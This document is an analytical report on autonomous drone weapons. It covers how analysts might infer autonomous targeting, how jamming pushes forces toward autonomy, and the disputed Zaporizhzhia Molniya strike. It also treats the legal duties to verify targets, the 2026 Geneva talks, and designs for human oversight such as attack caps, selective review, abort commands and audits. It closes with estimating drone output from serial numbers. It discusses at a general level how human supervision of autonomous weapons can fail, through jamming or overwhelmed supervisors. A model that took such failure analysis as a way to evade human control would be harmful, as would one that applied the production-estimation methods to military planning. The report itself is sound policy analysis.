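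This inference is much better than one from production, because it is about drones in use at the same moment. But it also depends on how many operators are available. One person can't fly 300 FPV drones, but Ukraine already has at least 300 crews that could fly one each. It would be hard to bring all those crews within range of one target and keep their radio links from interfering with each other, so the inference is stronger for 300 drones over one village than for 300 along a whole front.

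Kallenborn also acknowledges that drones following GPS routes set before launch could look much the same. He therefore gives more weight to drones that adapt to events. If a convoy scatters and the drones split up to chase the separate vehicles, nobody could have set their final routes in advance.

Machines can adapt without choosing their own targets. The robots in DARPA's exercises planned their own routes, but a person triggered their missions. Flying around an obstacle or filling the gap left by a crashed drone shows only that drones can navigate and coordinate. Even when software assigns drones to individual vehicles, a commander may already have approved those vehicles as a group.

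Kallenborn also suggests that sensors could detect drones reacting faster than a person can. That would help identify autonomous targeting if the drone reacted by switching to a new target. If all it did was follow a swerving truck in the last few seconds, it might be using terminal guidance on a truck that a pilot had marked.

Suppose an analyst initially sees a 10 percent chance that the drones in an attack choose their own targets, then observes behaviour that is five times more likely if they do than if they don't. The estimate should rise to about 36 percent. If the analyst can also rule out preset routes and human pilots, so that the behaviour is 20 times more likely under autonomy, the estimate should instead rise to about 69 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why checking for other explanations matters more than counting drones. The most convincing evidence would probably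 be a large group of drones splitting up to attack vehicles that arrived after launch, while jamming blocks every radio link to their operators.

### How jamming encourages autonomy

Jamming also gives forces a reason to use autonomous weapons, regardless of how many they use. The pilot of a radio-controlled FPV drone receives the camera picture over one signal and sends steering commands over another. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies. If the noise is much stronger than the signal, the pilot loses the picture, the controls or both.

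A drone's radio link to its pilot usually becomes less reliable as the drone approaches its target. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If a drone is ten kilometres from its pilot and 500 metres from a jammer of equal power, the jammer's signal reaches it 400 times as strong as the pilot's. Hills and buildings can also block the pilot's signal when the drone flies low.

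One way to counter jamming is to run a thin fibre-optic cable from the pilot to the drone. Radio noise does not affect the cable, and the pilot can watch the target and change the drone's course until impact. Choussat gives a range of up to 40 kilometres for these drones. Their spread shows that a force can avoid jamming without giving software any role in choosing targets.

Another answer is terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a vehicle while the link still works and software keeps the drone pointed at it after the link fails. A person still chooses the target, but may be unable to stop the attack if a child runs into the road. By early 2026, drones that could finish an attack without the operator were increasingly common at the front, according to Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* report. The summary calls this "independently targeting", a phrase that does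 not distinguish between following a target that a pilot has marked and finding one without help.

A force can also remove the link, leaving nothing to jam, and let the drone find a target by itself. An operator then has a fan-out of zero after launch, and the denominator of the control ratio is zero whether the force sends one drone or 10,000. Heavy jamming gives a force as good a reason to choose this option for a single drone as for a large fleet.

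Because of jamming, high production may even be a sign that weapons still depend on people. Choussat says 75 percent of some types of drone never reach their targets, and he counts radio links and human guidance among the weaknesses that defenders exploit. At that rate, a force has to launch four drones for each one that arrives. According to LB.ua's *Сили безпілотних систем з вересня уразили майже 188 тисяч цілей* (2026), Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces reported 435,700 strike missions and 188,145 targets hit between September and November 2026, or about 2.3 missions per target. Kallenborn says that Russia and Ukraine need so many drones because they lose so many. If software let more drones get through, each side could do the same damage with fewer.

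### The Zaporizhzhia petrol station

A disputed case from Libya suggests that autonomous weapons might appear in small numbers first. A 2021 UN report said that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in 2020. Russell treats this as an autonomous attack. Kallenborn calls it an allegation and notes that the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied it, while accepting that Turkish drones could work that way. The quoted phrase could also describe a remotely piloted drone.

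Investigators have more physical evidence from the Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The drone dropped towards the station but hit the wall of a building next to it, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap model that Russia produces in large numbers.

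Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the *New York Times* investigation published that August. Ukrainian specialists examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas that had hit the city. They believe that software, not an operator, chose the target, probably a propane tank. The table lists their findings and how far each supports this account.

| Finding | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
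|---|---|---|
| Cameras but no antennas for an operator's signal | Nobody steered the drone by radio | It could have followed a preset route |
| About six drones flying together without transmitting | None was sending a picture back by radio | All six could have had preset routes |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer | The drone could analyse its own camera images | The computer might only have been navigating |
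| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could find its way without GPS | Someone could have preset the exact target |
| Code for recognising and attacking certain objects | The software could choose the final target | Whether it did so in this strike |

The code is the crucial evidence, because everything else in the table would fit a drone that used its camera to reach a point chosen by a person. The specialists could read the code because the computer was not encrypted. However, they work for one side in the war, and nobody outside Ukraine appears to have published an independent check. Nvidia confirmed that the computer reporters photographed was its product, which supports the account of the hardware but not the account of what the software did. The photographs showed two largely intact drones of the same kind, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the one that killed the three people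 does not appear in the article.

The Ukrainian account seems likely. Several drones had the same unusual combination of parts, and Ukraine says it had found similar wreckage before July and that Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, was rightly cautious, telling the *New York Times* that if the findings were confirmed, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with this kind of AI killing civilians. The headlines of The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) omit that condition.

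If the account is right, this was fully autonomous targeting, because no person chose the object to hit and the drone had no link through which anyone could stop it. But a person chose the petrol station. A piloted drone sent there might have killed the same people, so the decision to attack a petrol station in a city matters at least as much as the software's choice of a tank.

Nobody could have anticipated the new system from the number of drones, because the group had only about six and Russia could easily have found six pilots. The Molniya's production figures would not have helped either, since the type was already in mass production and only some of the drones are known to have carried the system.

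Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said Ukraine's forces were also testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. It adds that no deaths from these systems had been reported. Both countries therefore seem to have reached autonomous target selection through small trials, while people continued to fly most of their drones.

### Whether indiscriminate attacks need less capable software

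Choussat argues that autonomous weapons could be used for mass killing before they are good enough for ordinary combat. At the front, software has to tell enemy soldiers from friendly ones, see through camouflage, ignore decoys and find the weak points of armoured vehicles. Recognition is much easier for an attacker who wants to kill civilians and doesn't care which ones. Choussat cites a remark from the Azov brigade, a Ukrainian unit, that an attacker with no concern for civilians can strike whatever is moving.

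The reasoning about recognition is convincing, and landmines are an extreme example. A weapon that doesn't distinguish between victims can work with a pressure plate. Russell argued in *Issues in Science and Technology* that an autonomous weapon is in many ways easier to design than a self-driving car, because armed forces would accept a weapon that works 80 percent of the time. The fact that today's software can't reliably tell two armies apart is therefore not a good reason to feel reassured about mass attacks.

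The claim that such attacks are close to feasible has weaker support. Choussat relies on separate demonstrations of navigation and of tracking people. He admits that combining them is still an obstacle, though he expects it to be overcome within years. A machine that performs one of these tasks in a trial may fail in a city full of obstacles and defences. Thousands of machines would also have to work at the same time, and there is no public evidence that anyone has managed this. The Zaporizhzhia drone missed the station even though it was probably looking for a fairly simple kind of object near a place that a person had selected.

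Choussat also accepts that most countries have little motive to develop weapons of this kind, because being able to tell targets apart is useful in battle. He expects interest mainly from weaker states that want to deter a stronger enemy, and from groups that such states sponsor. These actors also have the fewest trained pilots, so if one suddenly acquired a large stock of drones, ordinary piloted use would be a less likely explanation than it is for the same stock in Ukraine. The stock still would not show that the targeting was fully autonomous, because the drones could be meant for preset coordinates.

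Russia and Ukraine have a practical reason to keep people choosing targets at the front, because drones that can't recognise friendly troops might attack them. An army that sends drones into an enemy city has no friendly troops there to protect. Only respect for the law and fear of retaliation would stop it from letting such drones choose their own targets.

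## Must a human approve each target, and what could replace that approval?

No treaty requires a person to approve each target. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to establish certain facts before they use force, and lawyers disagree about whether software may establish any of those facts for them.

Three sets of rules matter most. The principle of distinction allows forces to attack only military objectives, combatants and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rules on precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets and reduce civilian harm, and to cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian.

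The main legal text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that the duty to verify targets is also customary law, which generally binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

### Whether one attack can cover many targets

All three sets of rules apply to "attacks", which Article 49 of the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". This could cover a single shot or a whole night of bombing. If a commander sends 100 drones to search a road for military vehicles, the definition doesn't settle whether this is one attack or 100, or whether an attack begins at launch or when a drone picks out a vehicle.

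The ICRC counts each strike as a separate attack that begins when someone activates the weapon, because people must make the legal assessments and cannot make them after that point. It cites a landmine treaty that applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine. Sari collects rival views, including one that a weapon attacks only when it releases force against a target. One scholar thinks the narrowest reading, which treats each firing as a separate attack, would effectively rule out autonomous weapons.

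Many states, including Australia, France, Germany, Britain and the United States, say that attackers should judge the military advantage from an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, provided the whole attack has defined limits. Its example is an air-defence system with several radars. Destroying one radar may achieve little, but destroying all of them opens the way for bombers, so a commander may count that larger advantage when weighing the civilian harm from each strike. A commander cannot combine the advantage from destroying unrelated trucks in this way. Even for the radars, the combined advantage only affects proportionality, and someone or something still has to verify that each target is a radar.

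Article 51 of the Protocol also forbids a bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective, so a commander cannot approve a whole town as a target just because it contains ten enemy positions. An international appeals court took a similar position in the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. Sari reports that the court refused to judge the attacks by the character of the zones where they took place and required a case-by-case distinction between civilians and combatants.

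### Whether software can verify a target

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify "the objectives to be attacked". Sari divides this duty into four tasks:

- gathering information about the target
- judging how reliable that information is
- deciding whether the target legally qualifies as a military objective
- confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that passed the earlier checks

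The last task is the difficult one for autonomous weapons. A commander can establish before launch that rocket launchers are military objectives, but this doesn't show that the object a sensor later detects is a launcher rather than a lorry. Nobody can complete the verification before launch, because the weapon hasn't found anything yet. Sari concludes that the duty continues after launch and that the weapon has to carry out part of it.

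The ICRC rejects that conclusion because it holds that people cannot delegate legal determinations to machines. It asks commanders to make sure in advance that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful. Sari replies that if people must do all the verifying and cannot finish before launch, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which neither the ICRC nor most states believe. Sari would instead drop the premise that people must do all the verifying, since Article 57 specifies how well each check must be done but not who or what must do it.

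Sari seems right that the law is about particular targets. Denmark and Norway both instruct their forces that a target's place on an approved list is not enough, because the supporting intelligence must still be current at the time of attack. But the ICRC's advance check is sometimes almost as informative as checking each target. If enemy warships are the only things in an area that could trigger the weapon, checking the area and the target profile tells a commander almost as much as checking each ship. If civilian vehicles could also trigger it, the advance check doesn't settle whether a particular target is lawful, and Sari's approach is only as reliable as the weapon's software.

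Sari still requires people to help verify a target, other things being equal, if they could feasibly do so with more confidence than the machine. But what is feasible depends partly on military needs, and Sari accepts that human checks could sometimes slow an attack so much that it is no longer worth making. The ICRC is stricter. It says choosing a fast autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from taking a precaution that another weapon would have allowed.

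The ICRC's point applies especially to mass attacks, because a force that sends 1,000 drones to their targets within the same minute has created its own shortage of reviewers. If it could have spread the strikes over several hours with little military disadvantage, its claim that review was not feasible would be weak.

Approving each target separately doesn't guarantee a high standard of proof. According to Sari, Norway requires that a target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Britain gives a target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial. The United States requires a good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation. If every target only just met the Norwegian standard, almost half of the approved targets could be unlawful.

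### What the major military powers require

American policy doesn't require a person to approve each target. Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgment could be a decision about one vehicle, or about where and when to launch a weapon that finds vehicles by itself. The June 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The deadline fell in September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

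In April 2026 the Pentagon also approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how the American armed forces choose targets. The Pentagon has not released the document, but Bloomberg News reviewed it, and NDTV carries Bloomberg's report. The doctrine says that in current systems a human initiates actions, and it envisages moving to systems in which AI initiates them while a human monitors. It adds that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide any.

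A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This does not contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. But the official did not define "critical", and the department could abandon a press statement much more easily than a directive.

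Since 2022, Britain's stated policy has been that weapons need "context-appropriate" human involvement, which also does not require approval for each target. Britain now has plans for autonomous targeting, which Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, argues raise concerns about human control and civilian casualties.

Russia has long argued that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide how to control its own weapons. If Ukraine's account of the Zaporizhzhia petrol station strike is right, Russia does not in practice require a person to choose each target.

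China has supported banning some autonomous weapons but defines them narrowly. Its 2022 working paper for the treaty talks in Geneva listed five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, including the absence of human control throughout the mission and no way to stop the weapon once it has started. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, adding an abort command would make it acceptable, even if nobody ever had time to use the command.

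### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit how its technology is used. The AI company Anthropic, whose Claude model American forces used in the Iran campaign, fell out with the Pentagon over the model's terms of use. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons", according to NDTV.

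In late February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

Amodei's objection was about reliability, so it could weaken as the technology improves, whereas the ICRC's objection to machines making legal judgements would not. Anthropic's terms also allowed decision support, and would not have ensured that the people approving strikes in Iran checked the targets carefully. A supplier's refusal can delay a government that wants autonomous weapons only until the government finds another supplier.

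### The 2026 talks in Geneva

The main international talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. From 2024 to 2026, a group of experts from these states worked on the "elements" of a possible agreement and had to adopt them by consensus.

Their June 2026 draft, as Sari describes it, called for human judgement and control at a level that would depend on the circumstances, but not for constant direct control. Sari objects that the draft did not identify which tasks software may perform. Several delegations complained that the idea of human judgement and control was vague, that states understood it differently and that it did not clearly reflect existing law. Some states also feared that a broad definition would restrict weapons they already use lawfully.

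The next draft would have banned weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the draft as a basis for negotiations but asked for it to also ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft by the same group, had included the rule on military objects, but the states later removed it.

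The ICRC illustrates the need for this rule with a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops. The bus is a military objective while it carries soldiers but becomes civilian again when it returns to its normal route. If a commander launches a weapon in the morning to look for that bus, the bus may be full of schoolchildren by the time the weapon finds it. A tank is much less likely to change status within a day.

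The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September without deciding whether an eventual agreement should be binding, according to a United Nations transcript. Italy's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) described the result as an agreement by all 128 parties on the basic elements. But Turkey put on record that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standards, according to another United Nations transcript. It also said the work should not serve as a step towards a binding agreement, because the document was meant to record where states already agreed.

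A review conference in November had to decide the next step. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 66 of the 128 parties as ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. According to Yeni Şafak, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS, most countries supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed it. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead.

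The experts now have two years to do this and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating one immediately, a step 163 states had urged in a UN committee the month before.

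### Approving a group, an area or a number of attacks

If people do not approve each target, they can still approve something larger, such as a whole column of vehicles. A commander would then judge whose column it is, whether attacking it is worthwhile and who else is nearby. The commander can also spend longer on the decision, because 100 checks of 36 seconds take as much labour as one check of an hour.

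But nobody examines the individual vehicles, and mistakes tend to occur together. Suppose any check has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. With 100 separate checks, the force would hit one wrong vehicle on average. A single check of the whole column has a 1 percent chance of getting all 100 vehicles wrong, perhaps because they belong to refugees. The average is the same, but the worst case is far more serious. Separate checks can also share a cause of error, such as an old photograph, though a reviewer who looks at each vehicle has more chances to notice a problem.

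Approving a group of targets also fails if the group changes before the attack. Norway requires forces to identify a person again if they lose sight of that person before attacking. A similar rule for vehicles would cancel the approval when the column scatters or the reconnaissance drone loses sight of it. The June draft from Geneva would not treat a weapon as autonomous if people had determined the "specific target or group of targets", so it is important to settle when an approval lapses.

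A commander who doesn't know of any particular target can approve a class of targets within a set area and time. This keeps the judgement about what kind of object is worth attacking and how many civilians are likely to be there. It gives up any knowledge of the object that the weapon will hit. The expected number of mistakes depends on how many civilian objects come within reach:

expected wrong strikes = civilian vehicles per hour × hours active × share mistaken for military vehicles

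Suppose 12 civilian lorries an hour use a road, and the software mistakes 2 percent of them for army trucks. Over two hours, the expected number of wrong strikes is about 0.5. Over ten minutes, it falls to 0.04. A shorter period also leaves less time for conditions to change. If fighting breaks out nearby and 300 lorries carrying families flee down the road, the expected number rises to 6, and the commander's original estimate no longer holds. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to situations where civilians are absent, and would also limit the area and duration of their use.

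The choice of target class affects what share of strikes are mistakes. The ICRC compares a weapon triggered by a type of enemy submarine with one triggered by civilian pickup trucks that soldiers have taken over. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger the first weapon, but families may be fleeing in the same model of truck that triggers the second. Better sensors would not solve this, because the difference is who is using the truck.

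A force could also cap the number of attacks that each authorisation allows. The Convention on Cluster Munitions has a comparable limit. It permits certain weapons that release smaller munitions, but only if they carry fewer than ten, each designed to detect and engage a single object. With a cap of five, the brigade facing 100 vehicles would attack five of them, then check the results before approving more.

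The cap limits the damage from a bad decision and makes a person look again between batches, although nobody reviews the vehicles within each batch. If 10 percent of the weapon's choices are wrong, there is a 41 percent chance that the first five strikes include a mistake. With a cap of ten, the chance rises to 65 percent. A larger batch is therefore more likely to reveal that something is wrong, but it also risks more lives. The cap achieves little if renewal is a formality, since a commander who spends ten seconds on each of 20 batches could approve the whole column in little more than three minutes. It achieves nothing if the commander may issue all 20 authorisations at once.

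### Bringing a person back in

Another approach lets software attack when its confidence is high and refer uncertain cases to a person. Suppose it finds 1,000 targets. It rates 800 as high-confidence, and 2 percent of those are wrong. The other 200 are uncertain, and 30 percent of those are wrong. Reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors they see.

| Arrangement | Targets people review | Wrong targets attacked |
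|---|---|---|
| People review every target | 1,000 | 30 |
| People review only uncertain targets | 200 | 40 |
| People review only uncertain targets and use the extra time to catch 85 percent of errors | 200 | 25 |

In this invented example, selective review can do better than reviewing every target, but only if the force gives reviewers the saved time. If it uses that time to attack more targets, the result is the one in the middle row or worse.

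Selective review never catches the 16 errors that the software made with high confidence. Such errors could be much more common in war than in testing, especially if the enemy uses disguises or decoys. Sari's comparison of two Israeli weapons shows why confidence means different things in different systems. The Harpy looks for emissions from hostile air-defence radars, and those emissions are what make the object a target. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, recognises targets from visual features that its software has learned. Its confidence is a good guide only if those features reliably distinguish military objects from civilian ones.

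The system also needs a rule for when nobody answers. Sari argues that a machine that holds fire below a set level of confidence respects the legal presumption that a doubtful target is civilian. A weapon could also break off its attack whenever it detects civilians nearby, so that it would not have to judge proportionality. This would require less of the software but make the weapon far less useful in most places where people live. It would also be hard to avoid all damage to civilian buildings and other property this way.

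An abort command gives people a chance to stop attacks that the weapon has already chosen. The ICRC says that almost all autonomous weapons in use today have a supervisor who can intervene, though mines are an exception. The supervisor can still respond to something new, such as an ambulance arriving. But nobody has to be persuaded before the attack goes ahead, so a supervisor who is busy or distracted permits it by doing nothing.

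Suppose a drone chooses a vehicle 500 metres away as its target and flies towards it at 25 metres per second. The supervisor has 20 seconds before impact, enough to check two targets if each check takes ten seconds. If 30 such drones choose their targets at the same moment, 28 attacks go ahead without a check.

Jamming can make the command useless. A force could program its drones to break off when they lose contact, but the enemy could then defeat the entire attack with a jammer, so the force has a strong reason to program them to continue. The ICRC wants weapons that users cannot deactivate to destroy or disable themselves, with a backup that makes them harmless once they no longer serve their purpose. A 1907 treaty on naval mines already contains similar rules for mines that their users no longer control.

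An audit after an attack can be far more thorough than a check during it. Investigators can compare images from before and after, interview survivors and read the weapon's logs. They can also find a widespread problem without examining every strike. If 5 percent of the targets were wrong, a random sample of 59 strikes would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one error.

An audit takes place after an attack, so it cannot meet the legal duty to verify targets beforehand or save the people killed. It is useful only if the force acts on the findings before its next attack. It also depends on records that armed forces may not keep. Overton criticises Britain's defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, an auditor could check whether the software followed its instructions but not who was killed.

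### A radar at sea and people in a town

A commander might send one autonomous weapon to search an empty stretch of sea for one type of naval radar, and another to search a town for enemy fighters. Both weapons operate for an hour within a fixed area. These limits are equally strict in both cases, but they are much less useful in the town.

| | Military radar at sea | People in a town |
|---|---|---|
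| What the weapon detects | A known radio emission | Appearance, movement or carried objects |
| What else could match | A neutral navy's radar of the same type | Police, guards and civilians carrying tools |
| How quickly the target's status can change | Usually slowly | Within seconds |
| Who else may be harmed | The crew and perhaps ships nearby | Neighbours, and anyone who relies on damaged water or power supplies |
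| What a commander can check beforehand | Which ships are in the area | Very little about the person the weapon will find |

At sea, a commander can do much of the necessary work before launch. Staff can compare the search area with shipping data, make sure no neutral warship there uses the same radar, and limit the weapon to one strike. These limits still apply if the enemy jams the weapon's link, since they don't depend on contact with a person. The remaining risk is that a neutral ship enters the area unexpectedly or that the enemy ship surrenders. For a short mission over a well-watched area, that risk may be no greater than the risk that a hurried reviewer makes a mistake.

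In the town, the legal question is what people are doing and what they intend. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who plans to sell them remains protected, but one who takes them to help the enemy may be a lawful target during the theft. The two could look identical on camera. Soldiers may also surrender in many ways, and a man putting down his rifle may move much like a man preparing to fire it. Anyone who is surrendering, unconscious or too badly wounded to fight is protected, even if they were fighting a minute earlier.

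Using such weapons in large numbers makes this worse. The ICRC warns that a swarm could strike people who are already wounded, because they still match the target profile, and leave no survivors. Depending on how the attacker used the swarm, this could violate the ban on fighting without giving quarter.

Limits on area and time would do little to prevent this, and a cap would only reduce how often it could happen. Software could refer doubtful cases to a person, but it would first have to recognise that a gesture was ambiguous. A supervisor with an abort command could save a man who raises his hands, but only if the supervisor was watching the right picture at that moment and had a working link and a few seconds to act.

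## What can outsiders learn from production figures?

Armed forces keep most of their targeting rules and records secret. Drone factories are harder to hide, because they take up land, hire thousands of people, buy parts abroad and make weapons that often end up as wreckage in enemy territory. Outsiders can therefore estimate how many drones a state makes, sometimes quite accurately, but they learn little from the total about who chooses the targets.

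### Estimating output from serial numbers

During the Second World War, Allied analysts learned to estimate German output from a small number of captured weapons. Manufacturers stamp serial numbers on equipment so that they can trace defects and supply the right spare parts. If a factory numbers its products from 1 upwards, and outsiders are equally likely to recover any of them, the formula is:

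estimated total = highest number seen × (1 + 1 ÷ number of samples) − 1

Suppose investigators recover five drones, and the highest serial number is 1,840. The estimated total is about 2,207. The five serial numbers leave gaps below 1,840 that average 367 unseen drones. The gap above 1,840 is probably about the same size, so the formula adds 367 to the highest number.

An estimate from five drones is still very uncertain. The factory must have made at least 1,840, and a 95 percent confidence range extends to about 3,350. With 20 drones and the same highest serial number, the range would end at about 2,140.

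The wartime work was more complicated than applying the formula. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how a unit at the American embassy in London began with tyres in 1943 and moved on to tanks. The unit collected about 1,200 tank chassis numbers, mostly from captured documents such as log books and repair records. Germany gave each type of tank its own series of numbers and divided the series among manufacturers, who didn't use every number. The analysts noticed that the numbers clustered in the lower part of each block of 100. For one type, 42 percent fell in the first quarter of the block and 10 percent in the last. They used this pattern to work out how many numbers the factories had skipped.

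After the war, the Allies could compare the results with the records of the German armaments ministry. The table gives tanks per month.

| Month | Actual output in German records | Estimate from serial numbers | Earlier Allied estimate by other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The serial-number estimate for June 1940 was 39 percent too high, but the conventional estimate was eight times the real figure. The serial-number estimates for the other two months were within 10 percent of the real figures.

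The analysts could sometimes estimate production accurately from the parts of very few weapons. Shortly before the Normandy landings, they had only two captured Panther tanks. Each tank had 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and each tyre carried the number of the mould that had produced it. The analysts used these numbers to estimate how many moulds existed, and British manufacturers told them how many tyres a mould could make. They concluded that Germany was building 270 Panthers a month in February 1944, close to the actual figure of 276.

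### When serial numbers mislead

The same unit also made large mistakes. It couldn't make sense of the numbering on finished V-1 flying bombs, so it counted their components instead. It estimated that Germany had made 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944, when the real number was probably no more than 6,000. A shortage of sheet metal had slowed final assembly while other factories kept turning out parts.

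The estimate of assault gun production for 1942 was 71 percent too low because field teams preferred to record markings from tanks, and one collector was known for favoring Panther tanks. The first report on V-2 rockets underestimated production by 65 percent because Germany had numbered its test rockets in a separate series and never fired them at Britain or Belgium, where the Allies collected fragments.

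A producer can deliberately distort estimates based on serial numbers. It can start at a random number, skip blocks of numbers or give each factory its own series. If two factories both number their drones from 1 to 2,000 with identical markings, outsiders who recover five drones, the highest numbered 1,840, will estimate that 2,207 exist, when the true total is 4,000. Skipping numbers makes the estimate too high, which might appeal to a state that wants to look stronger than it is.

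The most thorough defence against outsiders estimating production from serial numbers is to draw the numbers at random from a very long list. The factory then needs a lookup table to tell when it made a particular drone, and recalling a faulty batch becomes harder. These drawbacks would be a nuisance with a tank that needs spare parts for years, but they probably matter much less with a drone that flies once.

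Stockpiles cause a further problem even if the producer assigns serial numbers honestly. Investigators recover drones that a force has launched, so the sample may include none from a large reserve of the newest ones.

### How many Gerans does Russia make?

The Geran-2 is Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136, a long-range attack drone. Its main factory is in the Alabuga special economic zone at Yelabuga, in Tatarstan. Leaked documents set out a plan to supply 6,000 drones by September 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Drone Fragment Offers Clue About Russia’s Shahed-136 Production Rate* (2023). The first 600 would use Iranian parts, the next 1,332 would have Russian-made airframes, and the remaining 4,068 would also have Russian-made engines.

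Wreckage of Russian Geran-2 drones carried the serial numbers Ы002 in July 2023 and Ы089 in August. In October a video showed part of one numbered Ы421, so the numbers seemed to be rising with production. Long War Journal inferred that Russia had built at least 420 drones in that series in about four months, or 3.5 a day, and warned that the true number could be much higher.

The wartime formula adds little here. The July and August drones can't count as extra samples of the October total, because the factory had not yet built the later drones in those months. That leaves a single sample, from which the formula gives an estimate of 841, with a 95 percent range of 421 to about 8,400. Other Gerans carried numbers beginning with M or K. The M series came from Iran, but outsiders could not explain the K series.

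Albright, Anokhin and Faragasso (2024), in *Alabuga's Production Rate of Shahed 136 Drones*, estimated the plant's output from the Ukrainian air force's counts of drones launched. They started with the roughly 4,000 that Russia had launched by the end of 2023, then subtracted 1,100 launched before Alabuga began supplying the army and 600 that Iran had sent to the plant disassembled. The remaining 2,300, spread over nine months, come to about 256 a month. At that rate, Alabuga would have made about 1,000 drones in the four months for which the serial number implied at least 420.

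This method assumes that Russia launches whatever it builds, and that Ukraine detects every launch and doesn't mistake decoys for armed drones. Albright and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses. Launches rose from 426 in July 2024 to 790 in August, but Russia may have been using up a stockpile or adding decoys rather than nearly doubling its output in a month. They put output at about 4,700 drones a year, although their monthly average of 444 would give more than 5,300. The lower figure matches the average for January to July, so they may have left August out.

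Satellite images are better at showing growth than output. CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* traces the site from two unfinished buildings in late 2021 to a complex of up to 116 buildings by early 2026. Finished housing could hold about 20,000 workers. Covered walkways connected many of the buildings, and nearby was a new earth-covered bunker, a type usually used to store explosives. An image from November 2023 in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Satellite Imagery Update on Alabuga Shahed 136 Drone Factory* shows snow on every visible roof except those of the two drone buildings, presumably because they were warm inside.

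A warm roof suggests that people are working under it, but it doesn't show how many drones they finish. CSIS accepts that images alone can't confirm production rates or the type of drone. The whole Alabuga zone grew by 340 hectares in the year to May 2026, and work was under way on more than 450 others, according to Ukrinform's *Alabuga Special Economic Zone, where Russia manufactures Shaheds, expands by 340 hectares*. Only part of the zone makes drones, so its area is an even rougher guide to drone output.

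The highest figures come from reports that outsiders can't easily check. CSIS cites reports of more than 5,500 drones a month. bne IntelliNews' *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors* cites an August 2026 statement by Ukrainian military intelligence that Russia was making about 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones a month. The agency also reported new construction at Alabuga, but the purpose of the buildings was unknown, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says*.

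| Period | Evidence | Drones per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Contract plan | 148 |
| July to October 2023 | Highest serial number | At least 105 |
| April to December 2023 | Launches | 256 |
| 2024 | Contract plan | 226 |
| January to August 2024 | Launches | 444 |
| By early 2026 | Reports cited by CSIS | More than 5,500 |
| August 2026 | Ukrainian military intelligence | About 3,000, jet-powered models only |

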